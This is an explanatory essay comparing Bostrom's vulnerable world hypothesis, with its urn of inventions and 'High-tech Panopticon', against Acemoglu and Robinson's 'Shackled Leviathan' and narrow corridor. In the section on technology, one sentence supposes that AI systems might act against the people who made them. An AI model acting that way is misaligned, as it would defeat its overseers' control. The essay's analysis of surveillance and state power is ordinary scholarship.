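# The vulnerable world hypothesis compared with the shackled Leviathan

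## What problem do both ideas try to solve?

The vulnerable world hypothesis and the shackled Leviathan are two ideas about how much power a state should have. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing dangerous acts and working together across borders. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson used the name "Shackled Leviathan" for a state strong enough to keep order, facing a society strong enough to control it. They argue that liberty depends on such a state and that few have existed.

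Both ideas try to solve an old problem in political thought. People need protection from one another, but anything powerful enough to protect them is also powerful enough to abuse them.

### Hobbes's argument for a strong state

The classic case for a powerful protector comes from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade of civil war. Hobbes asked how people would live without a government, and his answer doesn't require anyone to be unusually wicked. Two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house has to expect that others will band together and take it, since they have only one person's strength to fear. Knowing this, people arm themselves, travel in company and lock their doors at night.

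Hobbes called this condition "Warre". By his definition, people are at war whenever they are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance of peace, even when no one is fighting. Much of the harm comes from fear, since few people will farm, build or trade if they expect to lose the proceeds. Hobbes therefore concluded that life without a state is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".

People want to escape this condition because they fear death and would like a comfortable life. Hobbes argued that to do so, they must all submit to a single common power that keeps them in awe. He named it Leviathan, after the sea monster in the Book of Job. It could arise by agreement, when each person promises every other to hand over authority, or by force, when one contender subdues the rest. Hobbes held that the ruler has the same rights in either case. He also thought it mattered fairly little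 whether a monarch, an aristocracy or a popular assembly ruled, though he found monarchy the most convenient. He thought people would be better off fearing one ruler than fearing all their neighbours.

Acemoglu and Robinson take seriously Hobbes's view of how bad life is without a state. They rely on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who compiled evidence on 27 stateless societies that anthropologists had studied over the past two centuries and estimated that violence killed more than 500 of every 100,000 people each year. The homicide rate is about 5 per 100,000 in the United States and about 0.5 in Norway. At 500 per 100,000, a person's chance of dying violently within fifty years is between a fifth and a quarter.

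The comparison is a little unfair to the stateless societies, because their figure includes deaths in wars between groups while the American and Norwegian figures count only murders. But war does not explain the whole difference. Among the Gebusi of New Guinea, the rate in the 1940s and 1950s was almost 700 per 100,000, and most of the killing happened in peacetime. This was apparently because the Gebusi believed that witchcraft caused every death, including deaths from illness, so each death set off a hunt for the culprit.

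Not all stateless societies were this violent. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe the Akan of West Africa, where a British administrator of the 1850s found the roads as safe for merchants as the best in Europe. The Akan kept order through custom. Villagers gathered under a tree to hear disputes, and the guilty party paid in palm wine or, for serious offences, a sheep and some gold dust. But people without a master were easy targets for slavers, so most submitted to the authority of a chief or kin group. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Hobbes's, that life without a state has often been extremely violent and that people in the peaceful stateless societies were not very free.

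### When the state is the danger

The historical record supports Hobbes on one point. Killing declined once states formed and began to enforce their laws, and murder rates in Western and Northern Europe are now 1 per 100,000 or lower. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this but reject his assumption that any sufficiently powerful state will do. Their first counterexample is Nazi Germany.

The example is about what social scientists call state capacity, a state's ability to achieve its objectives. These often include enforcing laws, collecting taxes and providing roads or schools, and may include waging war. Capacity depends above all on a bureaucracy whose officials are present across the country and have the means and motivation to carry out their orders. The German state of the 1930s had a great deal of capacity, while the Congolese state, which is missing from large parts of its territory, has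 very little.

After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazi government decided to expel Austria's Jews, but collecting the documents each emigrant needed from different offices took far too long. Adolf Eichmann, an officer in the SS, the Nazi party's paramilitary organization, combined the offices into a kind of assembly line. A person with a shop or a bank account went in at one end, passed from counter to counter, and came out with only a passport and an order to leave the country within a fortnight. In eight months 45,000 Jews left. Eichmann was promoted and later coordinated transport for the Final Solution, the murder of Europe's Jews, where he solved similar bottlenecks. The German state killed six million Jews and 200,000 Roma, and it imprisoned, tortured and killed great numbers of its own citizens.

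This state was a Leviathan by Hobbes's definition, because Germans submitted to a single will, stood in awe of it, and were not at war with one another. But Acemoglu and Robinson describe what Germans suffered as a war of the state against its citizens. A state with high capacity can wage such a war, because capacity measures only how well a state achieves its aims, whatever they are.

A follower of Hobbes might answer that the Third Reich was a monstrous exception and that the usual choice is between an imperfect ruler and chaos. Acemoglu and Robinson reply in *The Narrow Corridor* that such states are common, and their next example is the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which possibly 45 million people starved while the Communist Party took their grain. But the follower of Hobbes is right to fear chaos. When Syrians rose against Bashar al-Assad in 2011, the state vanished from much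 of the country and armed groups, including the Islamic State, took its place. By the time Acemoglu and Robinson wrote, as many as 500,000 people had died, out of a pre-war population of about 18 million, and some 11 million had fled their homes. Many places in Syria went from a despotic state to no state, and neither gave Syrians what they had marched for.

They had marched for liberty, which Acemoglu and Robinson, borrowing from the philosopher Philip Pettit, define as the absence of dominance. A person lives under dominance when someone else has the power to coerce or harm them at will, even if that power is never used.

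### Why technology reopens the question

Modern states have kept Hobbes's bargain mostly by punishing crime, and have never been very good at preventing it. Police investigate a murder, a court convicts the murderer, and the prospect of prison deters many others, but some murders still happen. A country of 60 million people with an annual murder rate of 1 per 100,000 has about 600 murders a year. These are terrible for the victims and their families, but they don't threaten the country's survival.

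Bostrom asks what would follow if technology made it easy for one person to do vastly more damage. If just one in a hundred of those 600 killers could destroy a city and wanted to, the country would lose six cities a year. Punishment is of little use against such people, because some of them would not mind dying and so much would be destroyed before any trial. Hobbes had assumed that a lone attacker was a limited danger and that large-scale harm took many people. Bostrom points out that even well-run states contain a degree of anarchy because they cannot fully control what individuals do, and that this has been tolerable only because individuals could not do much damage.

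Bostrom's remedy for this kind of danger is preventive policing, or detecting and stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. Police already do some of this when they arrest people for planning an attack, but ordinary policing can tolerate an occasional failure. Bostrom's version requires the state to stop practically every such act, including those by people whom no punishment would deter.

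Preventive policing on that scale depends on surveillance, the systematic observation of what people do, whether by an officer, a camera or a program that reads messages. Surveillance can be narrow, as when inspectors track a few laboratories or the police follow a suspect. It can also cover nearly everyone all the time, which is usually called ubiquitous monitoring. Bostrom thinks narrow surveillance would help against some dangers, particularly in biology, but that only ubiquitous monitoring would give civilization a general defence against technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction.

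Artificial intelligence would make it affordable to watch everyone, since software can interpret far more video and audio than any police force could. It may also be one of the dangers. An AI catastrophe is mass death, or a lasting loss of human control, that comes about through AI. Someone might misuse a system to build a weapon, developers might race one another and neglect safety, or the systems might act against the people who made them. Bostrom mentions in a note that a leading developer in such a race might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

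Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, includes among the possible catastrophes a repressive and unusually long-lived dictatorship that its rulers maintain with AI. This is reasonable, since such a regime might be as hard to undo as a disaster. But a separate name for that outcome is clearer, because no one can weigh the harm that monitoring is supposed to prevent against the harm it might cause if both have the same label.

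### Where the two works came from

Bostrom published his article, funded by the European Research Council, in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019, when he was director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It is a work of philosophy that argues mostly through thought experiments. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He wanted to offer concepts for thinking about dangerous inventions, and a reason for stronger policing and global governance that debates about surveillance had mostly overlooked. He says little about the difficulties of building such powers and almost nothing about their drawbacks, because he considers these already well known. This leaves the hardest part of the problem to others. He also offers no verdict on the overall balance, so the article is not a recommendation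 to build a surveillance state.

*The Narrow Corridor*, published by Acemoglu and Robinson in September 2019, uses comparative history to try to explain how some societies achieved liberty, why most did not, and how this affected their prosperity. It follows their earlier books *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) and *Why Nations Fail* (2012). Acemoglu's interest was partly personal. In his Nobel lecture, *Institutions, Technology, and Prosperity*, Acemoglu (2025) recalls that he was starting seventh grade when the Turkish army seized power in 1980, and that soldiers stood at the gates of his school. He grew up wondering how politics and prosperity were connected. According to Five Books' *Books by Daron Acemoglu*, he and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

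Acemoglu and Robinson also had a more immediate motive. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, published the same week as the book, Acemoglu said that its history bears on urgent present problems, above all how to mobilize society without weakening laws and institutions. Computer surveillance was already a concern. The first chapter opens with three rival forecasts of the world's future: the triumph of liberal democracy, spreading anarchy, and the "digital dictatorships" that the historian Yuval Noah Harari expected AI to bring. Acemoglu and Robinson treat all three as possible and none as inevitable.

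The two works seem to have had no influence on each other. The reference list of Bostrom's article does not include Acemoglu, Robinson or even Hobbes, although the article's argument is strongly Hobbesian. *The Narrow Corridor* was in page proofs by May 2019, six months before the journal issue with the article came out, so it could not have been a reply to the published version. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" examines what powers a state would need to survive its own inventions, but not how anyone would control those powers. *The Narrow Corridor* is about that control, but its evidence comes from states that never faced a danger of this kind. Neither settles whether, if a technology made ordinary policing too weak, society could still control a state strong enough to stop the danger.

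## What does Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He puts this down to luck, since humanity has never been especially careful about what it invents. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

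### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. Nobody knew then that a bomb would take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom therefore asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

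Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to explain why, and that would have spread the secret further. Suppose he and Albert Einstein then convinced the American government to close every physics department. The banned physicists would try to guess what the danger was. Some would guess correctly, and sooner or later one of them would tell others. The government could try confiscating glass and batteries, but there would be far too much of both to collect.

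Some people would use the bomb out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, while the police raid private homes and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build one anymore. Survivors might still pass instructions for making the bomb down to the next civilization.

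The story is useful mainly as a test of ordinary responses to a dangerous discovery. Secrecy, a research ban and control of materials all fail in it, even if nobody is especially foolish. It isn't evidence that the urn contains a black ball, because nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to build.

### The hypothesis itself

The formal version has no urn. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

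- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No mechanism reliably gets states to solve global problems together, particularly when they think their vital security is at stake.
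- **Diverse motives.** People and states want many different things. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The policing standard is very demanding. No country meets it, not even Norway, where murder is rare.

The hypothesis concerns only what happens if the present condition continues, so someone can accept it without believing that civilization is doomed. The devastation it describes also need not be extinction. Bostrom counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. At today's population of about 8.2 billion, 15 per cent is 1.23 billion people. That is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish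 flu combined. The Great Depression shrank the world economy by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and output had largely recovered within a few years.

Bostrom chose this threshold to identify harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He suggests that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. This is probably right, but most disputes about surveillance are about whether it is necessary.

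### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization. The easier a technology is to use, the less harm each use has to do for it to count as Type-1. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in a year, a single success would be enough to devastate civilization. Some groups would try, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

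A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, only the side that fired first would have survived. Two governments that both wanted peace might then have gone to war out of fear of each other. A race between AI developers can have the same structure.

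In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have a reason to do a little damage, though none could do much alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it actually is, so people who mean no harm warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 through ordinary driving and heating.

In a Type 0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people in charge would go ahead even if they were all cooperating, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but such analyses can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with an upper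 limit of 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

### Why not restrict technology or change people?

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, or establish preventive policing or global governance. He thinks restricting technology and changing motives can offer only partial protection.

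Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is much more favourable to slowing particular lines of work while speeding up defences against them, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He would also have a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for everyone else, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

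Bostrom's case against a total halt to technological development is strong, but few people propose one. He objects that selective restriction may only buy time. It also requires some idea of which research could produce a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and it cannot give lasting protection if a weapon stays easier to develop than the defence against it.

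Bostrom estimates that changing motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger it poses by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. It may be about as likely to let an average person kill one million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone, a range of about four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the technology falls within a narrow band, where the full number could devastate civilization and half of them could not. That band is about 0.3 powers of ten wide (the base-10 logarithm of 2), and dividing 0.3 by 4 gives a reduction of 7.5 per cent. If the technology were so destructive that one attacker was enough, the residual would have to shrink to zero.

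The same problem arises when the danger comes from ordinary people. Bostrom imagines an act that saves anyone who does it some share of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would help only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent. Changing motives is more promising when only a few states hold the dangerous technology. The option of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

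### What policing and global governance would each do

The remaining options are preventive policing within states and global governance between them, and the type of vulnerability determines which one would help. Type 1 mainly requires preventive policing. Surveillance would do little about worse global warming, because emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards. It could even increase the danger if states could safely strike first, since Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. In that case, an authority that could make states keep their agreements would help.

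Some dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone else. Bostrom writes that a state which refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. This claim would give other countries grounds to override a society that had decided against surveillance, however well it governed itself otherwise. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the solution on everyone else, and the means need not be fully legitimate.

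However, the hypothesis supports only the power to very reliably suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the power to resolve international disputes that could end in devastation. It does not support policing opinions or minor crimes, although the same equipment could be used for that.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can speak to the wearer, ask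 for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors.

The system has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymous clip, and it goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them find it suspicious. In another, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear the tag. Encryption would offer no protection in the full version, because the cameras could see what people typed and read on their screens.

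Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether this is true depends on whether GDP is converted into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which allows for a dollar buying more in poor countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2019 at $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost about $1.08 trillion, which is 1.2 per cent of the first figure and 0.8 per cent of the second, so the claim was correct only at purchasing power parity. Market exchange rates are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing power parity is better for the officers' wages.

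At $140 per person, tags for 8.2 billion people would now cost about $1.15 trillion. That is 0.9 per cent of the IMF's projection for world output in 2026 at market exchange rates ($126.3 trillion), or 0.5 per cent at purchasing power parity ($222.8 trillion). If the $140 is in 2019 prices, adjusting for inflation raises the share at market rates to about 1.1 per cent. Bostrom's figure is close enough either way, and the main uncertainty is whether $140 per person would be enough, since he gives it only as an example. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, the tags would take 14 per cent of output, so richer countries would probably have to pay for them.

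Bostrom thinks the system might even save money if it "works as advertised", because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and cut spending on police, courts and prisons.

### How many innocent people would it flag?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. This figure is a guess, but it helps illustrate the problem of false alarms. One in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8,200 plotters. If the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it flags 8.2 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for every plotter. At one in 10,000, it flags 820,000, or about 100 for every plotter.

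Bostrom writes that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, there would probably be strong support for imprisoning people at the same hundred-to-one ratio, with a hundred innocent people locked up for every genuine plotter. In a world without universal monitoring, he suggests, the police might jail anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In the illustration, software that clears 99.99 per cent of innocent people would only just reach that ratio, and 820,000 innocent people would be in prison.

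In the Panopticon itself, a false alarm normally leads to a look from an officer and perhaps a question, which is much easier to defend. The workload might be manageable too. Even if the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 people worldwide every day and each case took ten minutes, about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all. It is less clear whether the officers could tell who was guilty, since assembling glass, metal and a battery can look like repairing a lamp. Bostrom acknowledges that much depends on whether dangerous acts can be told apart from behaviour that nobody wants to ban.

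The system would also miss some plotters. If each plotter could kill a million people, 1,230 successes would reach the 15 per cent threshold, so the system would have to stop more than 85 per cent of them. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough. Even if the system had a 99.999 per cent chance of catching each plotter, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that at least one of the 8,200 got through. To miss fewer plotters, the software would generally have to act on weaker signs and so flag more innocent people. False alarms would therefore be most numerous when the technology was most dangerous.

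### Why build it before anyone needs it?

Bostrom doubts that society could wait for a black ball to appear before building a system like the Panopticon. Building the system and making it reliable would take many years, on top of the time needed to win political support, and the warning might be much shorter. He imagines a biology laboratory publishing a paper, and a blogger then explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond.

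Bostrom is even less optimistic about waiting for international agreement. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated at any time. Getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced that danger and saved a large part of the more than $10 trillion that the world spent on them. Yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom therefore suggests that states could develop the surveillance and interception capabilities in advance without using them to anything near their full extent. Such a standby system would satisfy the hypothesis, because what matters is the state's capacity for preventive policing.

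The danger of this plan is turnkey totalitarianism, in which someone builds a surveillance system for limited use and a later ruler uses it for total control. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, writing for the Cato Institute in 2013, who imagined a government that installs compulsory cameras in every home and switches them on only with a warrant. The government might follow the law for years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and eventually someone might misuse them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

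Bostrom accepts that building such a system means running this risk, even if nobody intends to use it for totalitarian ends. One response is to design the system so that several independent parties must consent to its use, which he calls structured transparency. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, by removing the need for a hasty and less well-intentioned project during a crisis. He adds that some additional risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

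The argument about calm times is the most interesting of these, but it works only if the careful system replaces the reckless one. Bostrom concedes in a note that even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other systems that lack its democratic safeguards. Nobody could know a standby system's real rate of false alarms until it had watched large numbers of people, and it would help only if someone recognized the black ball in time to switch it on. For the fastest dangers, the monitoring would already have to be running, as Bostrom accepts for some scenarios.

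### What he concedes and what he doesn't claim

Bostrom briefly lists the main drawbacks of stronger surveillance and world government. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. It could also let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and people who thought everything was on the record might become bland and cautious. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, there might be no rival country left to show a better way. In a note, he considers rulers with an AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace workers. Such rulers would have less to fear from killing much of their own population, so the state itself could cause the devastation. He thinks in many cases they would also have less reason to do it.

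A surveillance dystopia could be worse than some of the disasters it was meant to prevent. Civilization might recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity, but a sufficiently secure dictatorship might last forever. In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that a global totalitarian surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential risk if it were bad enough. The case for monitoring therefore depends on how the probability of a black ball compares with that of permanent tyranny, and Bostrom estimates neither in his article.

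Bostrom presents the need for stabilization as one reason among others for stronger surveillance. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he leaves open. He thinks it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers.

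His later statements are consistent with this. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in August 2024, he said that some people had accused him of advocating the freedom tag, although he had chosen the name to stress how Orwellian it was. He said his instinct was to side with the "punks" against the state bureaucracy, but on reflection he was closer to agnostic about what would make the future go best. He thought life under close observation could resemble life in a small village or a kibbutz, where people know one another's record and a swindler can't just move on to the next victim. He also said it could be dystopian in obvious ways, for example if an AI searched everything a person had ever said for something to punish.

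In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), an interview online by February of that year, Bostrom judged that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from a possible stage where they could destroy civilization. He found information systems harder to judge, because if social media were pushing public debate towards some violent or insane state, people might not notice until late. In the 2024 podcast, he had said that a black ball would most likely come from something that AI made possible before it reached superintelligence, such as a tool for designing biological weapons or the use of AI for propaganda or surveillance.

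## How does a state become strong and stay shackled?

Acemoglu and Robinson classify states by how much they can do and how much say society has in what they do. An Absent Leviathan can do very little. A Despotic Leviathan can do a great deal, and ordinary people cannot influence how it uses its power. A Shackled Leviathan is also powerful, but people outside the government can watch it, organize against it and vote its leaders out.

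Acemoglu and Robinson call a state despotic when society has no means of restraining it, however well or badly it behaves. A kind ruler whom nobody could restrain would therefore still be a despot. China had around 350 re-education camps in 2012, where officials could hold people for up to four years without any legal process. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the camps as a result of despotism, not as what makes the state despotic.

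Absent Leviathans can look like ordinary states. Lebanon has a parliament, an army and a seat at the United Nations. But its religious communities divide power on the basis of a census from 1932, and the country has never held another because each community fears what the others might do with a stronger state. Parliament met only 21 times between the election of June 2009 and 2014. When the main landfill closed in 2015, rubbish piled up in Beirut. People in such places are not especially free, because clans, armed groups and strict customs restrict them in place of the state. Acemoglu and Robinson call the restrictions that custom imposes the "cage of norms".

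### The corridor

The main graph in *The Narrow Corridor* plots the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state and the elites who run it on the vertical axis. The power of society means people's ability to organize, act together and resist those who want to rule them. Most early societies start near the bottom left, where both are weak, and arrows show where they go from there.

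If the state starts out much stronger than society, it grows while society loses what power it had, and the country ends up with a Despotic Leviathan. If society starts out much stronger, it gains power while the state weakens until it has almost disappeared. Between these two cases is the narrow corridor, in which state and society both gain power.

The corridor doesn't reach the bottom left corner, where state and society are both weakest, because a country can enter it only after both have built some basic capabilities. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with the Tiv of Nigeria, who had no state when the British colonized them. The Tiv had norms, tied to a belief in witchcraft, for bringing down anyone who became too powerful. But they had no way to control an established ruler, so their only choices were a despot or no state.

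The figure's axes have no units, so nobody can use it to measure how close a country is to the edge. It is better for illustrating the theory than for testing it.

### Why constitutions are not enough

A country inside the corridor still has to solve what Acemoglu and Robinson call the "Gilgamesh problem", which is how to get the benefits of a powerful state without the abuses. The name comes from the Sumerian epic about Gilgamesh, king of Uruk, who built a splendid city but preyed on its people. When they prayed for help, the gods created Enkidu, his equal in strength, to keep him in check. At first Enkidu did so, fighting Gilgamesh in a doorway to stop him from raping a bride. But then the two became friends, and Enkidu no longer restrained him.

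The story shows a weakness of checks and balances. Institutions that are supposed to restrain each other may benefit more from cooperating, with no gain to the public. The same could happen between an intelligence agency and the court or committee that oversees it.

Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar argument about the American Constitution. The 1787 text left out most of the rights it later became famous for, including protection against unreasonable searches. James Madison and his allies wanted a stronger federal government, partly to rein in the unruly popular politics of the states. They accepted a Bill of Rights because several state conventions would not ratify the Constitution without protection for individual rights. In a 2019 interview with MIT News, Acemoglu described the origin of liberty in general as a messy process of people mobilizing to defend it.

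Constitutions are still useful in this theory. Any large group that wants to restrain a government has a collective action problem, since each member is tempted to stay home and let others do the work. Protests overcome this only occasionally, while elections and legislatures give people a regular way to act together. But written rules need people prepared to defend them. The American case is good evidence that mobilization produced the rights, but weaker evidence about how long they would last without it.

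### The Red Queen effect

Acemoglu and Robinson use "Red Queen effect" for a race in which state and society must keep up with each other to preserve the balance between them. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can and stay under the same tree. In the race between state and society, however, both become more capable.

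*The Narrow Corridor* uses ancient Athens as its main early example. When Solon took office in 594 BCE, many poor Athenians had pledged their own bodies as security for loans and lost their rights as citizens. Solon cancelled these contracts and banned new ones, which allowed far more men to take part in the assembly. He also let anyone bring a lawsuit, and gave state officials a role, previously held by a traditional chief, in enforcing the homicide law.

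Several tyrants then took power. One of them, Peisistratos, built roads and sent judges around the countryside, but he did not reject Solon's reforms. After a popular uprising in 508 BCE, Cleisthenes created a much more elaborate tax system and a council of 500 men chosen by lot. He also formalized ostracism, which let citizens vote to banish someone for ten years. They banished only fifteen people in 180 years, but every powerful man faced the threat. Athens therefore gained both a stronger state and more ways for its citizens to control it, although women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote.

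Competition is one of two forces that drive the race. Politicians and officials usually want more power, and wars, epidemics or economic crises give them reasons to ask for it. As the state grows, people have more cause to worry about it, so they form associations, demand new rights or elect different leaders. Those who run the state then have to become more capable to get their way.

The other force is trust. In *Nobel Laureate*, the text of a speech to the Atlantic Council, Acemoglu (2024) explained that people will let the state collect more taxes and information if they know an upstart politician cannot immediately seize the money or misuse the data. The United States has held a census every ten years since 1790, while Lebanon is afraid to hold one. Acemoglu and Robinson also point to Denmark, where people trusted the government to keep records of their internet connections without using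 them to spy on critics. They argue that the American government built similar surveillance in secret because its citizens would not have agreed to it.

Acemoglu and Robinson recommend an attitude they call "trust and verify", which means letting the state gain powers while society strengthens its control over them. The advice is sensible, though the evidence for it is only suggestive. Danes may trust their government because it has long behaved well, and it may have behaved well for reasons that have little to do with their vigilance.

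### How the race turns destructive

The Red Queen effect works only while each side expects the other to survive. It breaks down when the contest becomes zero-sum and each side tries to destroy the other. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is most likely when courts and parliaments can no longer settle conflicts impartially and part of the public stops trusting them. Their main example is the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler overthrew.

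Weimar Germany had an active society. Its people joined parties, unions and paramilitary groups in huge numbers, but many of them wanted to end the republic. In the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together won more than half the seats in parliament. After President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, the government used an emergency clause in the constitution to suspend basic rights that the constitution guaranteed, including the privacy of letters and telephone calls.

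Acemoglu finds some comfort in West Germany, which rebuilt a balance between state and society after the Second World War. He suggests that countries that left the corridor recently can return more easily, because part of the old balance remains. But West Germany returned only after it lost the war and foreign armies occupied it, so its case is weak evidence on whether a society can shackle a despotic state by its own efforts.

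### The formal model

Acemoglu and Robinson turned the theory into a mathematical model in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (*American Political Science Review*, 2022). The two players are society and the elite that controls the state. Each has a capacity between 0 and 1, which wears away unless the player keeps investing in it. The two compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The side with more capacity is more likely to win, but luck also matters.

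The results depend mainly on two assumptions. First, investment is most worthwhile when the players are evenly matched, because a little extra capacity is then most likely to change the outcome. Political parties spend most of their money in close races for the same reason. Second, capacity is harder to build when a player has very little of it. For example, setting up a country's first tax offices is harder than adding a few more.

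With these assumptions, the model has three stable outcomes. The state and society can both reach the maximum of 1, which Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state and which corresponds to the Shackled Leviathan. Either one can also fall to zero while the other keeps a moderate capacity. The outcome depends on where the country starts.

A worked example makes this easier to see. It uses the settings of the simulation in the article, except that the income at stake is 1, as in the main analysis. (The simulation's stated value is 0.6, at which both players would shrink even if they were equal.) As long as both capacities are above 0.35, each changes per unit of time by

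h/6.5 − 0.1, where h = (1 + cos πg)/2

and g is the gap between them. Here h is the benefit of a little more capacity, 6.5 reflects the cost of investing, and 0.1 is the wear. Both players grow if the gap is below about 0.40 and shrink if it is larger.

Suppose society starts at 0.5 and the state at 0.6. The gap is 0.1, so h is about 0.98, and both gain 0.05 per unit of time. The country stays in the corridor, with the state reaching 1 after about eight units of time and society about two units later.

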